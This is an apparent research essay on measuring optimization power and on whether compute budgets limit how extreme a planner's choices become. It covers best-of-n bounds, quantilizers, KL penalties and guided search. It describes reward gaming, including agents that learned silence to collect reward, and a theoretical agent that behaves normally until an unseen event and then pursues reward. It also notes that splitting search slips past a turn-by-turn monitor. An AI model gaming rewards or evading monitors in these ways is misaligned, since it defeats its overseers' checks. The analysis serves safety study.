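*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring each utility from the worst possible outcome. In place of p, it uses the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With the careful dispatchers as the default, a route that saves 10 minutes drops from 7 bits to 3.1, because they get most of their expected saving from routes that save 5. But the result depends on what counts as the worst outcome, even if that outcome cannot happen. Adding an imaginary delay of 1,000 minutes would bring the route back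 to almost exactly 7 bits. The post claims that such an addition could make the measure arbitrarily low, but working through the formula suggests that it instead brings back Yudkowsky's original count, since the differences between real routes become negligible compared with the delay.

The same post reviews a proposal by John Wentworth that converts a utility function into a probability distribution by making each outcome's probability proportional to 2 raised to its utility. Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to minimizing a quantity in bits. However, one extra unit of expected utility always counts as one extra bit, so the number of bits gained depends on the units chosen for utility. A planner that saves ten more minutes gains 10 bits if its utility is in minutes and 600 if it is in seconds.

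There is a mathematical reason why such attempts tend to disappoint. Suppose a measure of optimization should satisfy six conditions:

- It changes continuously with the probabilities and utilities.
- It stays the same if someone multiplies all utilities by a positive number.
- It stays the same if someone adds a constant to them.
- It is zero when expected utility equals its default value.
- It rises whenever expected utility rises.
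- The value for a random mixture of two actions is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities.

The last condition means that the measure is the expected value of some number assigned to each outcome. The fifth condition requires these numbers to rank all gambles exactly as the utilities do. A standard theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that the numbers are the utilities, apart from a change of zero and unit like that between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The fourth condition fixes the zero. The measure is therefore expected utility on a new scale, so it adds very little.

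Dropping the condition on mixtures allows other measures. Scott Garrabrant suggested using the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would yield an expected utility at least as high as the one achieved. Any disturbance beyond that minimum does not count. This measure satisfies the other five conditions, but it still needs a default distribution, so the taco problem remains. According to *Defining optimization*, an undated research page, there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. For questions about compute budgets, Yudkowsky's count is still the most convenient measure because it directly shows how rare a plan is, provided the baseline is explicit and nobody reads the bits as amounts of benefit or harm.

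### Power and effort

A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that its formula does not mention the number of trials. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) remarks that the debate over the term did not use computational complexity, the theory of how many steps a problem requires. The omission matters here because a compute budget limits the number of steps.

Optimization power, in Yudkowsky's sense, is how small a target the system hit, while effort is how much it searched to hit that target. Two problems from the comments on these posts show how much the two can differ.

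In the first problem, a program receives two numbers, x and z, and has to find y such that x + y = z. In the second, it receives a long logical formula and has to find values for the variables that make the formula true. Suppose that y has 100 binary digits, that the formula has 100 variables, and that each problem has a single solution. A random guess at either solution then has a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being right, so a correct answer to either has 100 bits of power. But the first problem takes one subtraction, whereas no known method solves every problem of the second kind quickly.

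The other example comes from a comment by a reader, Toby, on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky's post of 29 October 2008. A program must output 10 million binary digits, all of them the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible outputs qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, yet a few lines of code can do it. Producing 10 million digits that play as a pleasant song counts as fewer bits, because many more outputs qualify, but it is much harder to program.

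Yudkowsky replied that the first task is easy only for someone who sees the pattern. It would be harder than the song for a program that could only submit random strings to a black box until one was accepted. He preferred to keep the measure of power simple and treat effort separately, since a problem that stops one kind of search may be trivial for another. This is a reasonable definition, and it means that inferring a plan's bits from the number of steps that produced it requires knowing how the system searched.

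Several readers objected that, under this measure, exhaustive search would count as the most powerful optimizer because it examines every possibility. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, one participant answered that the bits depend on the outcome a system achieves. If an AI will be destroyed in a year and its exhaustive search needs longer than that, it achieves nothing and gets zero bits. The measure therefore applies to a whole system, including its hardware and the time it has.

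### Bits per step

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimization, measured by dividing optimization power by the resources used. A senior AI researcher had suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, but Yudkowsky thought these resources should count against a system's score. By his standard, evolution is unintelligent even though it produced butterflies, because human engineers need far less time and material to get results.

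The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing bits by resources makes little sense and that a production function would be better. A production function relates a system's output to its inputs, and a performance profile is one with computing time as the input. Yudkowsky agreed that his division was "a very naive method". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, their ratios are equal, but he thought the second was probably much better designed. Later bits usually take more computation than earlier ones, and with blind sampling each additional bit requires about twice as many draws. Yudkowsky was willing to accept a partial ordering, in which one system is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources.

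Even as a rough idea, the division clarifies what a compute budget does. Rearranged, it becomes

power = efficiency × resources used

A compute budget caps how much a planner can search, but not how many bits of optimization it gets per unit of compute. Suppose two van planners each open 1,000 search nodes, and one returns a 5-bit route while the other returns a 30-bit route. Both kept to the budget, but the second was six times as efficient. To turn the budget into a ceiling on bits, a regulator would also need an upper limit on efficiency, and methods that build on partial successes can be vastly more efficient than random guessing.

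The no free lunch theorems don't limit how efficient an algorithm can be on the particular problems it is used for. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that if an algorithm does especially well on one class of problems, worse performance on another class offsets the advantage, so no algorithm is efficient at everything. But a delivery firm only needs its planner to work on roads, and the theorems allow the planner to be extremely efficient there while being very poor at problems the firm will never have.

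The result of the division also depends on which resources someone counts. Yudkowsky noted that the programmers built Deep Blue once, while the machine had to search afresh in every game. Dividing by the computation in one game gives a much higher efficiency than dividing by that computation plus all the work of building the machine. A compute cap on each decision corresponds to the first calculation.

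### Extreme in what way?

When the objective and the reference distribution are fixed, a plan with a higher score never has fewer bits. Effects that the objective leaves out need not rise or fall with the score or the bits. The four plans below are invented, and the reference distribution for their bits is what the firm's staff would do without a planner.

| Plan | Minutes saved | Improbability | Effects outside the score |
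|---|---|---|---|
| Drive down the pedestrian street | 20 | 13 bits | Serious danger to people on foot |
| Cross a bridge that opened this morning | 40 | 1 bit | Almost none |
| Load 13 parcels so that the next one is always nearest the door | 1 | 32.5 bits | None |
| Take the usual route, carrying contaminated feed to five farms | 0 | 0 bits | An outbreak of livestock disease |

The bridge gives the highest score in the table, but half the dispatchers would have used it anyway. So a plan can have an extreme score because circumstances changed, even with hardly any optimization.

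The loading plan is one of about 6.2 billion ways to load 13 parcels, so a crew that loads at random would almost never produce it. Yet a planner can find it just by reversing the delivery order, and its largest effect is that the driver finishes a minute early. If the crew already loaded its vans this way, the same plan would have zero bits of optimization.

The feed delivery is the reverse case. Any dispatcher would have chosen this plan, so its score and probability both look ordinary, and the damage comes from something the planner never considered. Yudkowsky gives a starker example of high stakes with few bits, in which a single switch determines whether the world survives and is equally likely to be in either position. Setting it correctly takes one bit of optimization, and a system that preferred the other outcome would also need one bit to set it wrongly.

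To capture effects like these, Armstrong suggested measuring how far an AI moves the world from the status quo. He had earlier proposed such measures for building AI systems with reduced impact, and here he would use them to detect large changes. This is closer to what people fear than a count of bits, but someone must still decide which changes matter. For example, a new bridge changes traffic across a whole town, while the contaminated feed may at first affect only a few animals.

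A plan's improbability indicates harm only to the extent that harmful plans are rare in the reference distribution. Plans that use the pedestrian street are plausibly rare, because careful dispatchers know the danger and avoid it. But dispatchers don't know that the feed is contaminated, so they have no reason to avoid it. A limit of 10 bits would rule out the pedestrian street and the harmless loading order but allow the contaminated feed.

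## Blind sampling, where a budget does bound improbability

A planner that uses blind sampling stays within a limit on bits as long as its compute budget is small. It draws complete plans at random from the reference distribution, scores each one and returns the best, without using earlier scores to choose later plans. When the number of draws, n, is fixed, engineers call this best-of-n, and they often use it to improve a language model's answers without retraining the model.

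### At most n times as likely

Let B be any set of plans, such as all the routes that use a pedestrian street, and let p be the probability that a single draw lands in B. The planner can return a plan from B only if at least one of its n draws lands there. Each draw does so with probability p, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Therefore

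P(the planner returns a plan in B) ≤ np

This bound holds for any objective. Even if the score ranks every plan in B above every other plan, the probability of selecting a plan in B is at most np. In that worst case, if the draws are independent, the probability is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose one plan in a million is disastrous. With 1,000 draws, the planner has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning a disastrous plan. With a million draws, the bound np is 1, so it no longer limits the risk. If the score favours disastrous plans, the planner then returns one about 63% of the time.

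The limit also holds for each plan separately. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given plan, assuming no two plans have the same score. That probability is F^n − (F⁻)^n, where F is the probability that a random draw scores no higher than the plan and F⁻ is the probability that it scores lower. This is at most n(F − F⁻), which is n times the plan's reference probability.

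A compute budget limits how much a blind sampler can raise the probability of any set of outputs. A language model that writes van routes of 40 tokens each can draw 25 of them with 1,000 tokens, so no set of routes becomes more than 25 times as likely as it was in the reference distribution. The third claim about budgets, that they put a ceiling on extremity, therefore holds here for blind samplers when "extreme" means improbable under the reference distribution.

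The bound applies to a single choice, but a planner makes many. Suppose one reference route in a million causes a fatal accident. A firm that plans 1,000 routes a day without selection would expect one accident every 1,000 days. If it uses best-of-100 for every route, the bound allows as many as one every ten days.

### One bit for each doubling

The strength of best-of-n, in bits, depends on the share of the reference distribution that scores at least as well as the winner. For a single random plan, and assuming no ties, this share is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The winner's share is the smallest of n such numbers. The average of ln(1/share) for the smallest of n works out as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, and dividing by ln 2 gives bits. The result is close to

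log₂ n + 0.83

Doubling the number of draws therefore adds about one bit. The 25 routes that fit into 1,000 tokens give 5.5 bits on average, and 1,000 routes give 10.8.

A lucky run can beat the average, but the np bound limits how often this happens. Plans worth b bits or more have a total reference probability of at most 1/2^b, so the chance that n draws return one is at most n/2^b. With 1,000 draws, a result of 20 bits or more occurs less than once in 1,000 runs on average, and one of 30 bits or more less than once in a million.

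Researchers who work on language models usually report a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference distribution. To calculate it, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the planner has made each plan, then average over the plans it returns. Best-of-n makes a plan at quantile u of the reference distribution n × u^(n−1) times as likely. The average of ln u for the winner is −1/n, so the divergence is

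ln n − (n−1)/n

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). For 1,000 draws this gives 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. One reason it is lower than the 10.8 bits of strength is that even a single unselected draw has an average strength of 1.4 bits, whereas its divergence is zero.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence, so any error is on the cautious side. The gap can be very large when a few outputs are common. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs. The divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.7 nats, however many samples the planner draws, while the formula's value keeps growing. For the van's 120 orders, if all are equally likely, the divergence can't exceed ln 120, or about 4.8 nats. The formula is accurate when every output is so rare that the n draws hardly ever repeat.

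### The same bits, different scores

Turning a limit on improbability into a limit on the score requires knowing the shape of the score's distribution. The best of n draws is usually near the score that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. For a normal distribution, the probability of exceeding the mean by x standard deviations shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), and setting this equal to 1/n gives x = √(2 ln n). If the probability instead shrinks like x^(−α), a common kind of heavy tail, the same step gives x = n^(1/α).

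The table compares a standard normal score with a heavy-tailed one that has α = 2, a minimum of 1 and an average of 2. The driving time a van can save has a ceiling, so the heavy-tailed score would better suit something like the profit from a financial trade.

| Draws | Average strength | Divergence | Expected best score, normal | Expected best score, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 bits | 0 nats | 0 | 2 |
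| 1,000 | 10.8 bits | 5.9 nats | 3.2 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.8 bits | 12.8 nats | 4.9 | 1,772 |

Going from 1,000 draws to a million adds ten bits in both cases. The expected best score rises by half for the normal distribution and about 32-fold for the heavy-tailed one. (The formula √(2 ln n) gives 3.7 and 5.3 for the normal case, since it is accurate only for very large n.)

Limiting the divergence alone is weaker still. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the reference scores have a heavy tail, some policy reaches any average score you like with a divergence from the reference as close to zero as you like. The policy they construct slightly raises the probability of outcomes above a very high threshold. With the heavy-tailed score in the table, a random draw exceeds one million with probability one in a trillion. Raising this to one in 10,000 lifts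 the average score from 2 to about 202, with a divergence of less than 0.002 nats.

That policy makes the top outcomes 100 million times as likely, and best-of-n would need 100 million draws to do the same. The divergence stays tiny because it averages over everything the policy does, and the policy usually behaves normally. The np bound is a better guarantee against rare disasters because it limits how much more likely each individual plan can become. Kwa and colleagues showed that a bounded divergence does bound the average score when the tails are light.

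### What the top scores are made of

Whether drawing more plans leads to a better choice depends on the errors in their scores. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses best-of-n when each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and the true value has a fixed minimum and maximum. With normally distributed errors, the expected true value of the chosen plan never falls as n grows, and it approaches the maximum. With Laplace errors, whose tail shrinks exponentially, it levels off below the maximum. With heavier tails, it eventually falls back to the average of the reference distribution, so a huge budget does no better than picking a plan at random.

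This is because a very high score can come from either a good plan or a large error. Suppose a plan's true value is either 0 or 1. The table shows how many times more likely a given score is if the value is 1 than if it is 0. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the Laplace error has a scale of 1, and the third error's tail shrinks with α = 2.

| Error | Score of 5 | Score of 10 |
|---|---|---|
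| Normal | 90 | 13,360 |
| Laplace | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Heavy-tailed | 2.0 | 1.4 |

As a plan's score rises, the evidence that the plan is good keeps getting stronger if errors are normally distributed, but eventually weakens if they are heavy-tailed, because an error of 10 is then not much rarer than an error of 9.

Normally distributed errors are reassuring only if they are equally large for good and bad plans. Gui and colleagues showed that best-of-n can do worse than random selection if the errors are largest for the worst plans. Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found a similar effect for problems with right and wrong answers. If scores are normally distributed, wrong answers can win even with a lower average score, provided their scores vary enough. Suppose right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of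 1, wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and the two are equally common. Right answers are the majority of those scoring above 1, the numbers are equal above 2, and above 4 there are 17 wrong answers for every right one. The winner rarely scores above 4 when n is 5, but often does when n is 1,000.

A small budget can thus protect people from a flawed score by keeping the planner away from plans where the errors dominate. Gui and colleagues show that changing how the score relates to true value among the top fraction δ of plans can alter the expected true value by at most nδ times the range of true values, which is the np bound again. A flaw confined to the top 0.1% of plans has little effect on best-of-10 but may dominate best-of-10,000.

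So good results at a small budget are weak evidence about a larger one. In simulations with up to 512 draws, Gui and colleagues saw the true value rise and then fall for the error distributions with the heaviest tails. For a distribution with a slightly heavy tail (Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom), the true value was still rising at 512 draws, although the theory predicts that it will eventually fall.

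Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which developers train to score a language model's answers. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. This suggests that its errors are light-tailed too, but Kwa and colleagues' guarantee of good outcomes also requires the errors to be independent of quality, and they doubted that this was true.

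### A random choice from the top

Jessica Taylor, the first author of MIRI's agenda on mild optimization, had proposed a planner with a similar guarantee a year earlier. MIRI announced her paper in November 2015 with the example of a program that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, the quantilizer, ranks the plans in the reference distribution by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1%.

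The top fraction has total probability q, so choosing within it makes each plan at most 1/q times as likely as before. Let c be any cost that the score leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Then

expected c under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected c under the reference distribution

If a dispatcher's routes cause $2 of unscored damage on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes at most $200 on average, even if nobody knows what the damage consists of. The average reaches $200 only if all the damage comes from the top 1% of routes.

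Best-of-n satisfies the same inequality with n in place of 1/q, because the cost of the winning plan can't exceed the total cost of all n draws. But a quantilizer with q = 1/n always returns a plan from the top 1/n, whereas best-of-n misses that group about 37% of the time. The quantilizer's average strength is log₂ n + 1.44 bits, about 0.6 more than best-of-n under the same guarantee. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no rule gets a higher expected score without making some plan more than 1/q times as likely.

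A program can imitate a quantilizer by drawing 10,000 plans and choosing at random among the ten best. This makes each plan at most 1,000 times as likely as in a single draw, the same factor as best-of-1,000, but uses ten times the computation. Drawing 100,000 plans and choosing at random among the best 100 would use a hundred times the computation, and the factor would still be 1,000. The proportion of draws the program rejects limits the improbability, and in best-of-n the compute budget happens to set that proportion.

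Unlike a satisficer, neither planner is likely to hand the work to a second, unrestrained optimizer, as long as people rarely make such plans. GreaterWrong's page on mild optimization treats this as the main attraction of quantilizing, but adds that a quantilizer will tend to miss good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable to begin with. The np bound applies to good plans as well as bad ones. When only one plan in a billion would solve a problem, best-of-1,000 has at most a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

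The cost guarantee also depends on counting losses separately from gains. Suppose one route in 1,000 takes the driver past a house fire in time to prevent $1 million of damage, and another one in 1,000 causes a crash costing $1 million. The two cancel, so the firm's accounts would show no unscored effects on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 might never choose the route past the fire, and it might make the crash 100 times as likely, for an average loss of $100,000 a route. Carey concludes that when unscored effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only plain imitation of the reference distribution has a guarantee. He thinks this describes most open-ended tasks, since ordinary actions have complicated distant consequences. He leaves it to experiments to determine whether quantilizing is worthwhile for narrower tasks.

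### How many draws a choice takes

Economists and computer scientists use the term bounded rationality for decision-making with limited time, memory or computation. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a version built on sampling. The agent draws plans from a prior distribution and accepts each one with a probability that is higher for better plans. It doesn't compare plans with one another, and it stops at the first one it accepts.

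In mathematical terms, the agent's choices maximize

expected utility − (1/β) × divergence from the prior

The solution gives each plan a probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(βU), where U is the plan's utility. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) explains that an agent acts according to its prior when β = 0 and approaches perfect rationality as β grows. The λ in Marklund and colleagues' model of a capable maximizer has a similar role. *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012) describes β as a conversion factor between units of information and units of utility. A firm that switches from measuring utility in minutes to measuring it in seconds can therefore divide β by 60 and get the same choices, which avoids the problem that units cause for some other measures of optimization.

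To produce exactly these probabilities, the agent can accept each plan it draws with probability e^(β(U − U*)), where U* is the highest utility of any plan. The average number of draws is then e^(βU*) divided by the prior average of e^(βU). The table applies this to the van, with utility measured in minutes saved, U* = 20 and the careful dispatchers as the prior. One in 8,192 of the dispatchers' routes uses the pedestrian street and saves 20 minutes.

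| β, per minute | Average draws | Average minutes saved | Chance of the pedestrian route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 43 | 1.8 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 3,592 | 11.8 | 44% |
| 1 | 8,166 | 20.0 | 99.7% |

The pedestrian route's probability rises by a factor equal to the average number of draws, which is 43 at β = 0.2. No other route's probability rises by as large a factor, so the np bound holds here with the average number of draws in place of n. The strength of the choice and the amount of search rise together, consistent with the intuition about little time to think.

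Ortega and colleagues simulated such an agent with a million possible policies. Its utility rose more and more slowly as it searched harder. The number of policies made no difference as long as the distribution of utilities kept its shape. A blind sampler needs no more draws to find a one-in-1,000 plan among a billion plans than among a million, so a designer can't rely on a large number of possible plans to keep the sampler from finding bad ones.

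This agent never considers whether another draw is worth the time, as an agent using metareasoning would. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) explains that the agent's interrupted planning only looks to an outside observer like a trade-off between utility and the cost of information.

The match between draws and strength is also specific to blind sampling. A planner that used the road map could produce the same distribution of routes with much less computation. An agent whose prior already picks out the best policy examines only that policy, as Ortega and colleagues note.

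### Later draws that depend on earlier scores

People usually state the np bound for independent draws, but it holds whenever each draw, taken alone, follows the reference distribution. For example, if a faulty random-number generator made all 1,000 draws identical, the chance of a plan from B would be p, well under 1,000p. The formulas for average strength and divergence do need independence.

The bound fails once the planner uses scores to decide what to draw. If a program gives a language model the best route so far and prompts it for a faster variation, the next route no longer comes from the reference distribution. Selecting parts of plans separately also breaks the bound. A planner that picks the best of ten options for each of five legs makes only 50 draws, but it can make a complete route up to 10⁵ times as likely.

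Kwa and colleagues used a guided search to find text that blind sampling would, in practice, never find. They searched for text that Starling 7B-alpha would score highly, using the model's gradients to choose which tokens to change over 1,000 iterations. According to their figures, Llama 7B-chat would produce the best-scoring text about once in 10⁵⁸² draws.

### Imitating people who never did it

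The np bound is n times p, the probability that the reference distribution gives to a bad plan. With the courier firm as the reference, one route in eight uses the pedestrian street, and best-of-10 picks such a route 74% of the time. If every dispatcher would have carried the contaminated feed, p is 1 and the bound gives no protection at any n.

Checking that p is small can take a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in a million is disastrous, a tester must sample about three million random plans and find no disasters. The tester must also be able to recognize a disastrous plan.

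For an AI system, the reference distribution is usually a model trained to imitate people. Training penalizes the model heavily for ruling out something people do, but hardly at all for giving a small probability to something they never do. Suppose dispatchers never send a van along a railway line, and the model gives railway routes a total probability of one in 1,000. This error adds only 0.001 nats to its training loss. If those routes score best, best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time.

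*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result about this kind of mistake. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system to increase a reward, developers commonly penalize the system for diverging from a base model that predicts what people would write. The paper examines this safeguard with an ideal base model, which assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight.

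One of the base model's hypotheses is that people will act as they always have until some event that has never happened, and from then on will do whatever maximizes the reward. This hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary one until the event, so no amount of data from before it can change their relative weights. If the strange hypothesis takes Δ more bits to write, it keeps at least 1/2^Δ of the ordinary one's weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue near-maximal reward, and its divergence from the base model over its whole lifetime will be no more than about Δ bits, however safely the people behaved. More training data helps extremely slowly, because it takes a very long time to run out of simple events that have never happened.

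The theorem is less alarming than it sounds for a blind sampler with a small budget. The extra instructions must include the objective, a description of the event and a procedure for finding good plans, so Δ is probably at least a few hundred bits. A sampler would need roughly 2^Δ draws to have a good chance of finding the behaviour, which is about 10⁶⁰ draws when Δ is 200. The ideal base model is also uncomputable, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic.

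Their experiment involved much smaller divergences. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model, wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent earned a reward for how positive the reply sounded. Mixtral was also the base model, and the agent's design limited its divergence from that base to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. By the formula for best-of-n, 10 nats corresponds to about 60,000 draws.

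With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward every time. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behavior with moderate success. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and judged the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 85% of cases and better than the 20-nat agent in 89%.

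The agents used much of their allowance in the first few replies. After some silence, the base model predicts more silence, so staying silent uses very little of the allowance. In longer conversations with the same total allowance, empty replies were at least as frequent. A best-of-n planner making many choices in a row could drift in the same way, since each choice becomes part of the history from which the model predicts the next one.

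Ten nats correspond to a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student who writes "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agents moved far from how people actually behave while staying close to the model of people. The outcome was harmless, and the experiment didn't test the theorem's claim that policies with near-maximal reward are simple to describe.

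Cohen and colleagues proposed a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. If the set contains the true model of the people, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they would. A plan that people never make then has p = 0, and no number of draws will produce it. Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute such an imitator. They suggested approximating it with an ensemble of models, but where catastrophic outcomes are possible, they were reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

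## Guided search, where a small budget can reach extreme plans

The np bound on blind sampling no longer holds once a planner uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, which is called guided search. Most planners work this way. They change part of a plan, check whether the score improved, and continue from the better version. Guided search also includes methods that score unfinished plans, follow gradients, or use a heuristic, a rule for estimating which direction is promising.

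Guided search is the basis of an argument that a compute budget bounds only cost:

1. Many problems have structure, so the score of one plan, or of part of a plan, is evidence about the scores of others.
2. A searcher can exploit this structure cheaply.
3. Extreme plans are often reachable through it.
4. Therefore a small budget does not imply a mild plan.

If the argument is right, a budget cannot set a ceiling on extremity for every searcher, at least on problems of this kind.

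### A hundred yes-or-no choices

Suppose a delivery round involves 100 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use a toll road or whether to skip a safety check. Each choice saves or loses time regardless of the others. The planner sees only the total driving time. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible plans, and one of them is the fastest.

The planner starts by evaluating any plan. It then switches the first choice, evaluates the new plan and keeps whichever is faster. After doing this for all 100 choices, it has used 101 evaluations and found the fastest plan, which represents 100 bits of optimization. A blind sampler that draws 101 plans gets about 7.5 bits on average and would need around 2¹⁰⁰ draws to match the guided planner. Each additional choice requires one more evaluation from the guided planner but doubles the work of the blind sampler.

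The same method works whenever correcting a wrong choice always improves the score, as Doerr (2018) explains in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*. The survey covers black-box search, where a searcher can learn about the objective only by evaluating plans. The black-box complexity of a class of problems is the average number of evaluations that the best possible searcher needs on the hardest problem in the class. Because it applies to every black-box searcher, including ones not yet invented, it can show whether capping evaluations limits how strongly a searcher can optimize.

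For the delivery round, the limit can be well below 101. If every right choice saves exactly one minute, the total can take only 101 different values, so one evaluation provides at most log₂ 101, or 6.7, bits of information. The planner therefore needs at least about 15 evaluations to identify the best plan. Doerr describes a strategy of evaluating random plans and working out from their totals which single plan is consistent with all of them. When the number of choices, n, is large, this takes about 2n/log₂ n evaluations, a formula that gives 30 for n = 100.

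A more detailed score makes the search even shorter. Suppose the right choices are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 points and so on, and the planner knows which choice has which value. Every total corresponds to one set of right choices, just as every binary number has one set of digits. The planner can evaluate any plan, use the score to identify and correct the wrong choices, and have the best plan by the second evaluation.

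### Ten steps with ten options

Many plans consist of steps, and a planner may be able to score a plan before it is complete. If a plan has ten steps with ten options each, there are 10¹⁰ complete plans. A planner that scores all ten options for the first step, keeps the best, and does the same for each later step makes 100 evaluations. If the scores are reliable, it ends with the best of the 10¹⁰ plans, which represents 33 bits of optimization. The best of 100 complete plans drawn at random represents about 7.5 bits.

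Counting evaluations understates the difference between guided and blind search. If a language model writes the plans and every step takes the same number of tokens, 100 single steps use as many tokens as ten complete plans. A blind sampler with that token budget gets only 4.2 bits.

A planner without a ready-made score for unfinished plans can complete them quickly and score the results. *Breaking the Performance Ceiling in Reinforcement Learning requires Inference Strategies* (Chalumeau, Rajaonarivonivelomanantsoa and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, simulation-guided beam search. The method extends each partial plan with the actions a trained network ranks highest, simulates the rest of the plan using the network's top choices, and keeps the partial plans that led to the best results. It then repeats the process from those plans.

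Chalumeau and colleagues compared four ways of spending a fixed amount of time and hardware on a new problem: repeated sampling, tree search, further training on that problem, and a search through a family of differently specialized policies. Across 17 difficult tasks involving several cooperating agents, 30 seconds of search improved on the previous best results by 45% on average and by 126% in the best case. A trained system's first attempt can therefore be far from the best it can reach in half a minute. These figures measure scores, not how improbable the solutions were.

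### One in a billion by way of one in ten

A planner that samples only from the reference distribution can still reach very improbable plans if it selects among partial plans along the way. Suppose a language model that imitates careful dispatchers writes routes one turn at a time. A forbidden short cut requires nine unusual turns, and the model takes each one, given the turns before it, only one time in ten, so it writes the whole short cut once in a billion routes. Suppose also that each of these turns brings the van closer to its destination and so raises the score.

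The planner draws 100 first turns and keeps the roughly ten that start the short cut. It copies these until it has 100 partial routes again, draws a second turn for each, and repeats the process. After nine stages it has made 900 draws, and about ten of its routes use the short cut. It fails only if all 100 draws at some stage miss the next turn, which happens about once in 4,000 attempts. A blind sampler that draws 900 complete routes has less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding the short cut.

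This method is multilevel splitting. According to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015), it dates from the 1950s, and its purpose is to estimate the probability of events too rare for ordinary simulation. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) gives the basic version, which starts with N₀ simulations and makes R copies of each one that reaches the next level. If N of them reach the last of m levels, the estimated probability is

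N / (N₀ × R^(m−1))

With N₀ = 100, R = 10, nine levels and ten simulations at the end, this gives 10/(100 × 10⁸), or one in a billion. The van planner uses a variant that keeps the number of simulations the same at every level.

The user doesn't have to know the levels in advance. The adaptive version repeatedly discards the k lowest-scoring of its n simulations and replaces them with new ones that score higher (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014, *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*). Cérou and Guyader (2014) proved in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* that this is as precise as fixed levels in the best possible positions, with only a little extra computation.

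Splitting also defeats one natural safeguard. A monitor that checked the van's route one turn at a time would never detect anything rarer than one in ten, even though the whole route is far rarer.

### Skipping what cannot matter

Some search methods save computation by proving that they can ignore most of the possibilities. The classic example is alpha-beta pruning, which chess programs have used for decades. Suppose a program has established that one of its moves leads to an even position. It then examines a second move and finds that the opponent has a reply that wins the program's queen. It can abandon the second move without examining any other replies, because this one already makes the move worse than the first.

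The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, put the average number of legal moves in chess at about 35. Looking eight moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, leads to 35⁸ final positions, or about 2.3 trillion. If the program always examines the best move first, alpha-beta needs to examine only 2 × 35⁴ − 1 of them, or about three million. It chooses the same move as the full search after examining little more than a millionth of the final positions. A program without pruning can look only four moves ahead on the same budget.

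Real programs come close to this ideal. Plaat and colleagues report that several chess programs searched between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum. When their own three test programs searched a position deeply, the first move examined was enough to end that search at least 90% of the time. The programs found good first moves by searching to a shallow depth, storing the best moves, and trying those first in the next, deeper search. Chess programs also recognize positions they have already reached by another sequence of moves. At a depth of nine, this cut the smallest possible search by a further factor of four.

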